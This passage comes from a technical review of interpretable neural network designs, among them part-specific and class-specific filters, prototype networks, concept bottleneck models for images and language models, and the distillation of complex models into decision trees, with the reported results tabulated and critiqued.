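| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
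| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

Part interpretability rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and animal, with sheep in VGG-S as the exception. For VGG-16, the drop in location instability means that the typical deviation fell from about 44 pixels to 30 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is still not very precise. Location instability also fell on the other two data sets.

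Accuracy fell for all four networks. VGG-16 lost 3.3 percentage points, which more than tripled its error rate, from 1.3% to 4.6%. On the bird data, the losses ranged from 0.2 points for AlexNet to 2.4 for VGG-16.

The results were different when one network had to tell all six animals apart.

| Network | Part interpretability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.502 → 0.734 | 81.93% → 88.03% |
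| VGG-S | 0.435 → 0.601 | 78.15% → 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.723 → 0.897 | 89.71% → 91.60% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training makes later learning easier. Another possible explanation is the additional layer, which the ordinary networks in this comparison lacked. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two.

The networks also became more accurate on the 30 animals from ImageNet. VGG-M, for example, improved from 96.73% to 97.99%. But these figures average 30 yes-or-no answers for each image. If each image shows one of the 30 animals, a network that always answered "no" would be right 96.7% of the time. The six-animal results are therefore better evidence that the method can improve accuracy.

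### Separating the mask from the loss

The 2019 paper compares three versions of VGG-16 on Pascal VOC Part. All three have the additional layer but differ in whether they use the mask and the filter loss. The table shows their location instability.

| Version of VGG-16 | First of the two layers | Top layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Mask, no filter loss | 0.134 | 0.094 |
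| Mask and filter loss | 0.126 | 0.096 |

In the top layer, the filter loss made no useful difference once the network had the mask. The other three networks showed the same pattern, with differences of at most 0.002. The loss helped in the first of the two layers, where it accounted for more of the improvement than the mask. One likely reason is that the top layer receives maps that the mask has already cleaned up.

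Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a filter's total response fell inside the positive area of the mask before the network applied the mask. For VGG-16, this share was 37.0% without the filter loss and 56.6% with it. The loss therefore concentrates the responses, but 43% of the total still falls outside the region that the filter is supposed to represent. In VGG-M and VGG-S, more than half falls outside it.

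The loss also made filters more specific to one category. In a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish the six animals, filters trained with the loss had an average peak response of 106.7 to their own category and 5.1 to the others. Without the loss, the averages were 67.0 and 6.0. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used the strongest response of a single filter to decide whether an image showed a bird. VGG-16's filters averaged 72.1% accuracy in the ordinary network and 82.4% in the interpretable one.

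These results affect how we should read the part interpretability scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated the interpretable networks' scores after applying the mask. This is reasonable for describing what the next layer receives, since the mask is part of the network. But the ordinary networks had no mask, so the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 doesn't show that the filters themselves learned to detect only one part. Neither paper gives a score for a network with the mask but without the filter loss.

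### What the filters still leave unexplained

A person still has to find out what each filter detects by looking at the images that activate it. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for networks that each recognised one kind of animal. In the cat network, 56% of the filters detected eyes and 33% detected the nose and mouth. In the dog network, 39% detected the torso, 23% the legs and 17% the ears. Many filters therefore detect the same part, which is unsurprising because the method calculates the loss separately for each filter and does not reward filters for differing from each other.

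Knowing which part each filter detects doesn't explain how the network combines the filters' outputs. The layers after the interpretable ones are ordinary fully connected layers, in which every unit can use every filter's output. Later work builds decision trees on such filters to describe this combination. In Lipton's terms, the method makes some components of the network more decomposable, but nobody could simulate the whole network by hand. The two papers also don't test whether people can predict the network's answers more accurately, a test that Wong and colleagues ran for sparse final layers.

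Named filters can still help diagnose errors. When the network mistook another image for one of its target animals, Zhang and colleagues could show which region each filter had mistaken for a part. But the interpretable networks were somewhat easier to fool with adversarial changes, small alterations to an image designed to cause an error. The average change needed to fool VGG-M, for example, was 0.00243 for the interpretable version and 0.00302 for the ordinary one, although both varied considerably between images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the interpretable networks relying on parts and neglecting textures.

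The method also depends on conditions that many applications don't meet. It assumes one object per image, and the tests on a single kind of animal used images cropped around the animal. It also needs enough filters for every category. A layer with 512 filters could give about 85 to each of six animals, but it would have fewer filters than categories with ImageNet's 1,000. The method needs so many filters partly because the loss discourages categories from sharing them. Du and colleagues report that ordinary networks reuse the same parts across categories, so one wheel detector could help to recognise both cars and trucks. The filter loss would penalise that detector for responding to the second category.

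The experiments also excluded residual networks such as ResNet-50. Their skip connections add one layer's output to that of a later layer, so a single feature map can mix the patterns of several filters. The 2019 paper left out residual networks too, but two later papers apply filter-level methods to them.

### Filters for classes

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020), Liang, Ouyang and colleagues tie filters to classes instead of parts, and let similar classes share a filter. They train a table of gates, $G$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of class and filter. During part of the training, the network multiplies each filter's response by the gate for the image's correct class. If three filters respond to a cat image with 5, 4 and 2, and their gates for "cat" are 1, 0 and 0.3, the next layer receives 5, 0 and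 0.6.

The training loss has three terms:

$$\text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}^G) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g).$$

CE is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$. The first term uses the network's ordinary prediction $\tilde{y}$, and the second uses its prediction with the gates, $\tilde{y}^G$. The third adds a penalty if the gates' total exceeds a limit $g$, which keeps most gates near zero. Every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class. In practice, training alternates between passes with and without gates, because the gates block so many responses that training only with them would give too weak a learning signal. After training, the network runs without the gates, which require the correct label and so can't be used on a new image.

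On CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes, a residual network trained this way reached 91.92% accuracy, compared with 91.69% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Liang and colleagues report a drop from 69.76% to 67.84%, although they say that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. The drop suggests that limiting filters to a few classes becomes harder when there are many classes to distinguish.

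They also tested whether the filters mattered for their assigned classes. When they removed the filters with high gates for "plane" from the CIFAR-10 network, it could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to planes. Removing a filter gives better evidence of its role than a strong response does, since a filter can respond to a class without affecting the network's output.

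A class-specific filter is less informative than a part filter, however, because we can tell that it contributes to the answer "plane" but not whether it detects wings, a fuselage or the sky behind them. Liang and colleagues found that the filters' strongest responses overlapped more with the objects. For cats, the average overlap for a single filter rose from 0.38 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the filters respond more to the cat and less to the background, but it doesn't show which part of the cat they detect.

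### Groups of filters for parts and regions

The templates that Zhang and colleagues use also restrict the shape of a part. Each describes a compact spot around a peak, which suits a head better than a long tail or an expanse of sky. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore use no templates. They divide a layer's filters into groups and train filters in the same group to respond to the same part or region, and filters in different groups to respond to different ones. The loss compares filters with each other, so it also addresses the problem of many filters detecting the same thing.

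The similarity between filters $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images. It ranges from 0 for opposite responses to 2 for identical patterns. For the filters in group $k$, let $W_k$ be the sum of their similarities to the filters in their own group, and $B_k$ the sum of their similarities to the filters in all other groups. With $K$ groups, the loss is

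$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{W_k}{W_k + B_k}.$$

Each fraction is the share of a group's total similarity that lies within the group.

Suppose a layer has four filters. Filters 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do filters 3 and 4, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the similarity within each group is $2 + 2 + 2 \times 1.8 = 7.6$, including each filter's similarity to itself. The similarity to the other group is 4. Each fraction is therefore $7.6/11.6 \approx 0.66$, and the loss is about $-1.31$. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead, each fraction is $6/11.6 \approx 0.52$ and the loss is about $-1.03$, which is higher, so the first grouping is better.

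Shen and colleagues alternate between two steps in training. In one, they keep the network fixed and find the groups by spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by similarity. In the other, they keep the groups fixed and adjust the network to lower the loss. When there are several categories, they add another loss that encourages each group to respond to only a few of them. They applied the method to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks, usually with five groups for animals and 16 for detailed images of faces. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used no part labels in training.

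Dropping the templates also removes a safeguard against filters that respond to more than one part. The loss rewards correlated feature maps within a group, whatever parts the filters respond to. If every filter in a group responds to both heads and legs, their feature maps are perfectly correlated and the group scores well. The loss penalises this mixture only if filters in other groups also respond to those parts. The templates of Zhang and colleagues would penalise it directly, because the head and legs are in different places.

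### Why meaning needs an assumption

All three methods are meant to learn disentangled representations without labels for the factors that the units should represent. Liang and colleagues cite a proof by Locatello and others (2019) that unsupervised learning, which uses no labels at all, cannot do this without a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

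A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose images vary in two independent factors, size $s$ and brightness $b$, which both follow the same bell curve. Now define

$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and together determine every image just as well as $s$ and $b$ do. The images alone therefore give no reason to prefer separate units for size and brightness over two units that each mix them. Liang and colleagues also note that unsupervised disentangling methods are sensitive to their settings and to the random numbers used in training.

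The proof doesn't rule out the filter-level methods, because they use class labels and build in assumptions about what a meaningful unit is. Liang and colleagues assume that a unit serves one or a few classes, Shen and colleagues that several filters should represent the same unit, and Zhang and colleagues that a unit is a compact part that belongs to one category and appears in one place. When such an assumption is wrong, the loss can discourage filters from using helpful evidence. A zebra's stripes cover most of its body, so the templates penalise a filter for responding to all of them, even though they may be the best way to tell a zebra from a horse.

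## Which other constraints make a neural network readable?

The filter losses don't restrict how a network combines its filters, but two other designs constrain that last step. A prototype network adds up similarities between parts of an image and parts of training images. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties, such as wing colour, and then predicts the label from those properties alone. An ordinary network still computes the similarities or properties, and most objections to both designs concern that part.

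### Comparing an image with learned examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph of a bird into a seven-by-seven grid with a list of numbers at each position. A prototype is another list of the same length. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total. For each prototype, the network finds the grid position whose list is closest and calculates the similarity

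$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two lists, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. On a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for the head of that species scored 3.954 and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

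The final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a head prototype of its species and 4.392 against a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches give the species 10.9 points.

Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues may repeat the cycle:

1. They train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with the final weights fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for all others. Besides the classification loss, one term pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct species, and another pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species.
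2. They replace each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images of its species.
3. They adjust the final weights, with a lasso penalty on those that link a prototype to other species. This discourages arguments of the form "it is species A because it does not look like species B".

A prototype starts as a list of numbers that may not match any real image. The second stage replaces it with one that does, which gives each prototype a picture. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the prediction is confident enough. With ten prototypes per species, however, the proof applies only if the leading species is ahead by almost 14 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing contributed together, so test accuracy is more useful evidence. The table shows test accuracy on cropped photographs from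 the CUB data set, averaged over three runs.

| Base network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The constraint improved the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered the accuracy of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Chen and colleagues added up the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, an uninterpretable network. They argue that the combined model has the same interpretable form because it is a sum of similarities. But a reader has three times as many prototypes to check.

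### Do the matches look similar to people?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, but the third has to be tested, because the distance $d$ compares lists of numbers inside the network, and two patches can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person.

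In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that what ProtoPNet scores as similar can differ from what people see as similar. Deliberately crafted noise, and even ordinary JPEG compression artefacts, could lead the network to matches that made no sense to a human viewer. In a 2022 user study called HIVE, Kim and colleagues found that the similarity scores of prototype networks differed from people's own judgements. The explanations they tested, not all of which were prototype-based, increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and did not help people enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

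A defender of ProtoPNet can reply that the network uses these scores, so the explanation describes the calculation correctly even when the match looks odd. An odd match can also warn the user. But a picture of two wings side by side doesn't show whether the score came from their colour, their texture or something people can't see. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a separate method for explaining the learned prototypes. This method fills part of the gap, but that part of the explanation is then post-hoc.

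The boxes around matching parts may leave out pixels that affected the score. Chen and colleagues enlarge the seven-by-seven grid of scores to the size of the image and draw a box around the highest 5%, but each score can depend on a much larger area of the image than its own grid square.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model replaces pictures with words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into two functions. The first, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a list of predicted concepts, and the second, $f$, turns those concepts into the label. Since $f$ never receives the image, everything that affects the label has to pass through the concepts. The training data must give the correct label $y$ and the correct concepts $c$ for each image. Joint training minimises

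$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors in the label, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Koh and colleagues compared this with two schemes that train the parts separately. In independent training, $f$ learns from the correct concepts, although it will receive predicted ones when the model is used. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, then $f$ learns from its predictions, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make.

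They tested the schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The second was to identify the 200 CUB bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Model | Error in knee grade (RMSE) | Accuracy on bird species | Errors in bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% |
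| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 9.3% |

RMSE is the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. The ordinary network doesn't predict concepts, so its last figure comes from linear models that Koh and colleagues fitted to its activations after training. Those models made almost three times as many mistakes, which is a reason to build concepts in during training instead of looking for them later.

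The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data, so concept labels can partly substitute for data from more patients. On the birds, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. That gap understates the bottleneck's effect, because the ordinary network was trained without concept labels. A network without the bottleneck that was trained to predict both concepts and species reached 83.8%, 3.7 points higher than the joint model.

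The bottleneck helped when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background in the training images and shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The joint model's accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears on many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with one of them.

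### What happens when a person corrects a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, she can correct that value and run $f$ again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after several corrections. Each of these corrected a group of related attributes together, such as all those describing wing colour.

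The bird result is optimistic. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members had, so a correction supplied the species' typical attributes, which may differ from those visible on the particular bird. The simulation also assumed that people never misjudge an attribute, although Koh and colleagues left out attributes of parts that the photograph did not show.

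Independently trained models benefited most from corrections, because their $f$ had learned from correct concepts. Corrections could be useless after joint training. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the X-rays, so that the label mattered much more than the concepts, replacing every predicted concept with its true value slightly increased the error, because the model used its concept values in a way that no longer matched their names.

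For the X-rays, $f$ was a small neural network with three layers. A linear $f$ would be easier to read, and its accuracy without corrections was similar, but corrections helped it less. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A doctor may therefore prefer the linear version for inspecting the weights and the neural network for making corrections.

### When a concept carries extra information

The failure with a small $\lambda$ points to a more general problem called concept leakage. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings. A joint model could give "black wings" a value of 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for ravens. A reader would take both values as "yes", but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation "because it has black wings" then leaves out the difference that determined the answer.

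*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this by training models with a single concept in the bottleneck and comparing them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models performed about as well as that predictor, but the joint model had useful information about the label beyond the concept. Leakage may therefore explain part of why the joint model scored more than four points higher than the separately trained models on the bird data.

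When the two parts are trained separately, training no longer rewards leakage, but on the birds this also lost that lead. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a method by Havasi and colleagues that instead restricts what $f$ can receive. It treats each predicted value as the probability that a concept is present, uses these probabilities to draw random yes-or-no values for the concepts, runs $f$ on each draw and averages the results. If $f$ gives "raven" a probability of 0.2 for black wings and 0.6 for other wings, a predicted value of 0.9 for black wings leads to an average of 0.24, and a value of 0.7 leads to 0.32. The predicted value still affects the result, but $f$ can no longer treat 0.7 as a code for ravens.

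Leaked information also accumulates when many concepts feed one label. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a proposal, introduced with the image model VLG-CBM, to count the concepts that effectively contribute to a prediction. Researchers can limit this number to control leakage, and set it to the same value for each model to compare them fairly.

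### Who labels the concepts?

Labelling 112 attributes in each of CUB's 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. This may be practical for a hospital whose doctors already record the concepts, but many tasks have no agreed list of concepts.

One solution is to generate the list and the labels automatically. A language model lists properties that might distinguish the classes. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, then converts each image and each phrase into lists of numbers of the same length, so that an image's numbers are close to those of phrases that describe it. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes the resulting model, which calculates the similarity between an image and every phrase and predicts the class from those similarities.

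This removes the labelling work but weakens the meaning of the concepts. A high value for "yellow beak" now means that CLIP places the image near that phrase, which could happen even if the photograph hides the beak, because the bird's species usually has a yellow one. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that earlier methods ignore how uncertain such labels are. They estimate the uncertainty of each label that a language model provides, with guarantees that don't depend on the distribution of the data, and use this estimate in training. This can reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but people still need to check the concept names if a doctor is going to rely on them.

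### Concept whitening, B-cos networks and capsules

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, needs example images of each concept but no concept labels for the main training set. It replaces one of the network's normalisation layers with a layer that makes the units uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The new layer then rotates the units so that the examples of each concept activate one chosen unit as strongly as possible. The examples determine which rotation to use, whereas the images alone could not in the earlier case of size and brightness. Chen, Bei and Rudin report that the change did not harm accuracy in their image experiments. But the remaining units have no names and still affect the network's answer, so the named concepts alone can't explain it.

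B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, change the basic calculation of each unit. For weights $w$ of length 1, a unit computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; w^\top x$$

instead of $w^\top x$. With $B = 2$, an input in the same direction as the weights passes through at full strength, while one with a cosine of 0.5 gives only a quarter of that output instead of half. To produce a large output, training therefore has to align the weights with patterns that occur in the inputs. For a given image, the layers also reduce to one matrix, $W(x)$, whose product with the image is exactly the network's output. Its row for "dog" shows how much each pixel contributed to that answer. Böhle and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks. The explanation is local, however, since every image has its own matrix, and it shows where the evidence is without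 naming it.

Capsule networks represent an object or part with a group of units instead of a single unit. In the version that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published in 2017, each group outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that the object or part is present and whose direction describes properties such as position and tilt. Each lower capsule predicts the outputs of the higher ones and sends more of its own output to those where other predictions agree with it. A nose and a mouth that imply the same face would thus support the same capsule. In a network trained on handwritten digits, some vector entries turned out to control the thickness or slant of a stroke. Nobody assigns these meanings in advance, so people have to find them by changing one entry at a time and looking at a reconstructed image. The error rate on the digits was only 0.25%. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10,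 seven networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as ordinary convolutional networks when researchers first applied them to that data set.

### Concept layers in language models

Sun and colleagues applied the concept bottleneck to language models, starting with text classifiers. In their method, CB-LLM, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A separate model scores how similar each text is to each concept, and the language model learns to reproduce these scores in a layer with one neuron per concept. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class. CB-LLM used 208 to 476 concepts per data set.

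| Data set | Ordinary RoBERTa | CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | CB-LLM, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia categories | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction removes almost all of the loss in accuracy, but it uses the text's correct class label. If a concept belongs to a different class from the text, the correction sets the concept's target to zero. A positive review that complains about the price therefore trains the "overpriced" neuron not to activate. This makes the neurons better at predicting the class, but it also encourages them to encode information beyond the concepts they are named after, which is the same concern as leakage.

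When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the labels of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly implying that something was overpriced. The neuron mostly does what its name suggests, but it also determined the labels of the other 564 reviews. In a user study, people rated how well the neurons' names fitted the texts that activated them most. The names scored 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier concept-based method. Those ratings cover only the strongest activations, where a mismatch is least likely.

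Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed ordinary, unnamed neurons beside the concept layer in Llama3-8B. To keep the unnamed neurons from encoding the concepts too, they trained a small classifier to detect the concept from those neurons, and trained the neurons to make the classifier fail. On news data, setting a topic neuron to a high value produced text on that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this training.

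Sun and colleagues say the quality of the text did not get worse. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity rose on three of the four data sets and fell on the fourth. On Yelp, for example, it rose from 6.6 to 13.0. They consider such differences harmless because text that is not fluent can reach about 500. The concepts were just the data sets' labels, such as four news topics, so the readable part of the model covers only a small share of what determines each word.

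Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, extended the idea to a whole language model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with eight billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 that it learned without names. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the details. Before the final layer, the model rewrites its list of numbers $h$ for each token as

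$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers the named concepts, each with an activation $k_i$ and a fixed direction $K_i$. The second covers the unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions. After the last stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any token.

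On new text, named and unnamed concepts together supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share would be 87.5%, but a reader could name the source of only an eighth of the total. People can look for names for the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports unnamed concepts for British spelling and for the word "you" in six languages. But these names are post-hoc explanations, and each could be wrong.

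In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objects that training activations to match labels might make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, because a concept's contribution is a term in the sum and changing it changes the output. But the design doesn't ensure that an activation represents the concept it is labelled with. Guide Labs recognises the risk of leakage and, early in training, feeds the model correct concept values instead of predicted ones. It phases this out completely by the end of training, so the language-modelling loss can again push extra information into the named concepts.

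Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. According to Guide Labs, these models used at least twice as much computation and were trained on different data, so the gaps don't measure how much the concept layer affects performance. To measure that, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer and found that it lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The largest of those models used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, so the estimate for a model of Steerling's size is an extrapolation.

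## How is a complex model copied into a decision tree?

Copying fits a decision tree, called the student, to the outputs of the complex model, called the teacher. The teacher stays unchanged, whereas concept layers and prototypes build the constraint into the network itself. One could also fit a tree directly to the original data, so copying is worthwhile only if the teacher's outputs are better training data than the original labels.

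### Why a teacher's outputs can be better training data

One reason is that a good teacher's outputs contain less noise. Suppose 70% of a group of patients are ill, and five patients from the group end up in the same leaf. There is a 16% chance that most of the five are well, in which case a tree fitted to their diagnoses would mislabel the leaf. A teacher that has learned from similar patients elsewhere in the data may label all five "ill". It can also output the probability 0.7, which distinguishes this group from patients with a probability of 0.99, even though both groups get the same label.

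The teacher can also label as many new inputs as the user wants. A balanced tree of depth six has 64 leaves, so 1,000 training cases leave about 16 for each. If half of those 16 are ill, the standard error of that share is 12.5 percentage points, and chance strongly affects the choice of any further question. A program can generate 1,000 inputs that satisfy the leaf's conditions and have the teacher label them, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. These labels add information about the teacher but not about real patients, so they also help the tree copy the teacher's mistakes.

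### Trepan

Trepan, an early program of this kind, was published by Craven and Shavlik in 1996 to turn neural networks into trees. When too few training cases reach a node, Trepan generates more inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to it. The network labels these inputs, and Trepan uses them together with the real ones to choose a question for the node. Trepan models each feature separately, so it can generate combinations of values that never occur in reality.

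Trepan decides which node to expand next by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those inputs on which the node's current answer differs from the network's. If 30% of inputs reach a node and its answer differs from the network's on 20% of them, its score is 0.06. Trepan expands that node before one that receives 5% of inputs and differs on 40% of them, which scores 0.02.

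Trepan's questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" An ordinary tree needs five questions to express that rule. Trepan needs only one, but the reader may have to check all three conditions to answer it, so counting nodes makes Trepan's trees look simpler than they are.

### Sampling inputs for each node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a model of how the features vary together. Their method needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can be any kind of model:

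1. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. Each component is a bell-shaped cluster with its own mean and spread for every feature. One might represent younger patients and another older ones.
2. They start with a single leaf. For each leaf, they draw $n$ new inputs that satisfy the conditions on its path, and the teacher labels them.
3. They find the question that lowers the Gini impurity most, weighting each leaf by the share of inputs that reach it.
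4. They split the leaf with the largest drop, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit or no question helps.

The second step could be very slow. Breiman and Shang's born-again tree method, also from 1996, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf. Getting 1,000 inputs for one of 64 equally common leaves takes about 64,000 draws, and a rare leaf takes far more.

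Bastani and colleagues draw the inputs directly. The conditions on a path always reduce to at most one interval per feature, such as an age between 60 and 75. The features are independent within a component, so the new weight of component $j$ is proportional to

$$w_j \times q_{j1} \times q_{j2} \times \dots \times q_{jd}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the component's original weight, and $q_{ji}$ is the share of its bell curve for feature $i$ that lies inside that feature's interval. If the path sets no condition on a feature, the share is 1.

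Suppose two components have equal weight and a standard deviation of ten years, with mean ages of 40 and 70. For a node with the condition "older than 60", 2.3% of the first component's curve lies above 60, compared with 84.1% of the second's. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these give new weights of about 3% and 97%. The program picks a component with these probabilities, then draws each feature from the part of its curve that meets the node's conditions, so it doesn't have to discard any samples.

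Bastani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the copy converges to the tree that a greedy algorithm would build with unlimited samples. Enough sampling therefore removes chance from the choice of questions, but the choices are still greedy, so the copy can start with the wrong question if the teacher has learned an exclusive-or pattern.

More samples also made the trees more stable. When ten trees were extracted from the same diabetes model, pairs of trees had the same question at 52% of matching nodes with 2,000 samples per node and at 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

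### How close the copies are

The table gives fidelity for six of the 12 problems on which Bastani and colleagues compared their method with CART. They measure fidelity with the F1 score, which is 1 when the student assigns exactly the same cases to a class as the teacher does. The first column of numbers compares the teacher with the true labels.

| Data and teacher | Teacher's F1 | Fidelity with sampling | Fidelity of CART |
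|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology, random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology, neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Sampling gave higher fidelity on all 12 problems, but often by only about a point. The largest gain in the table is on the prostate data, which have just 97 patients. We would expect extra inputs to help most with so few patients, but the estimates are also least reliable there.

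The workshop version of the paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, also reports how well the trees predicted the true labels when both methods were limited to 31 nodes (16 leaves).

| Data and teacher | Teacher's F1 | Copy with sampling | CART copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Wine origin, random forest | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.890 |
| Wine origin, neural network | 0.795 | 0.755 | 0.751 |

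The copies scored 2.4 to 5.6 points below their teachers. In this comparison, CART also learned from the teacher's labels, but only on the original training inputs, so the results show how much the extra inputs help, but not whether a copied tree scores higher than one fitted to the true labels.

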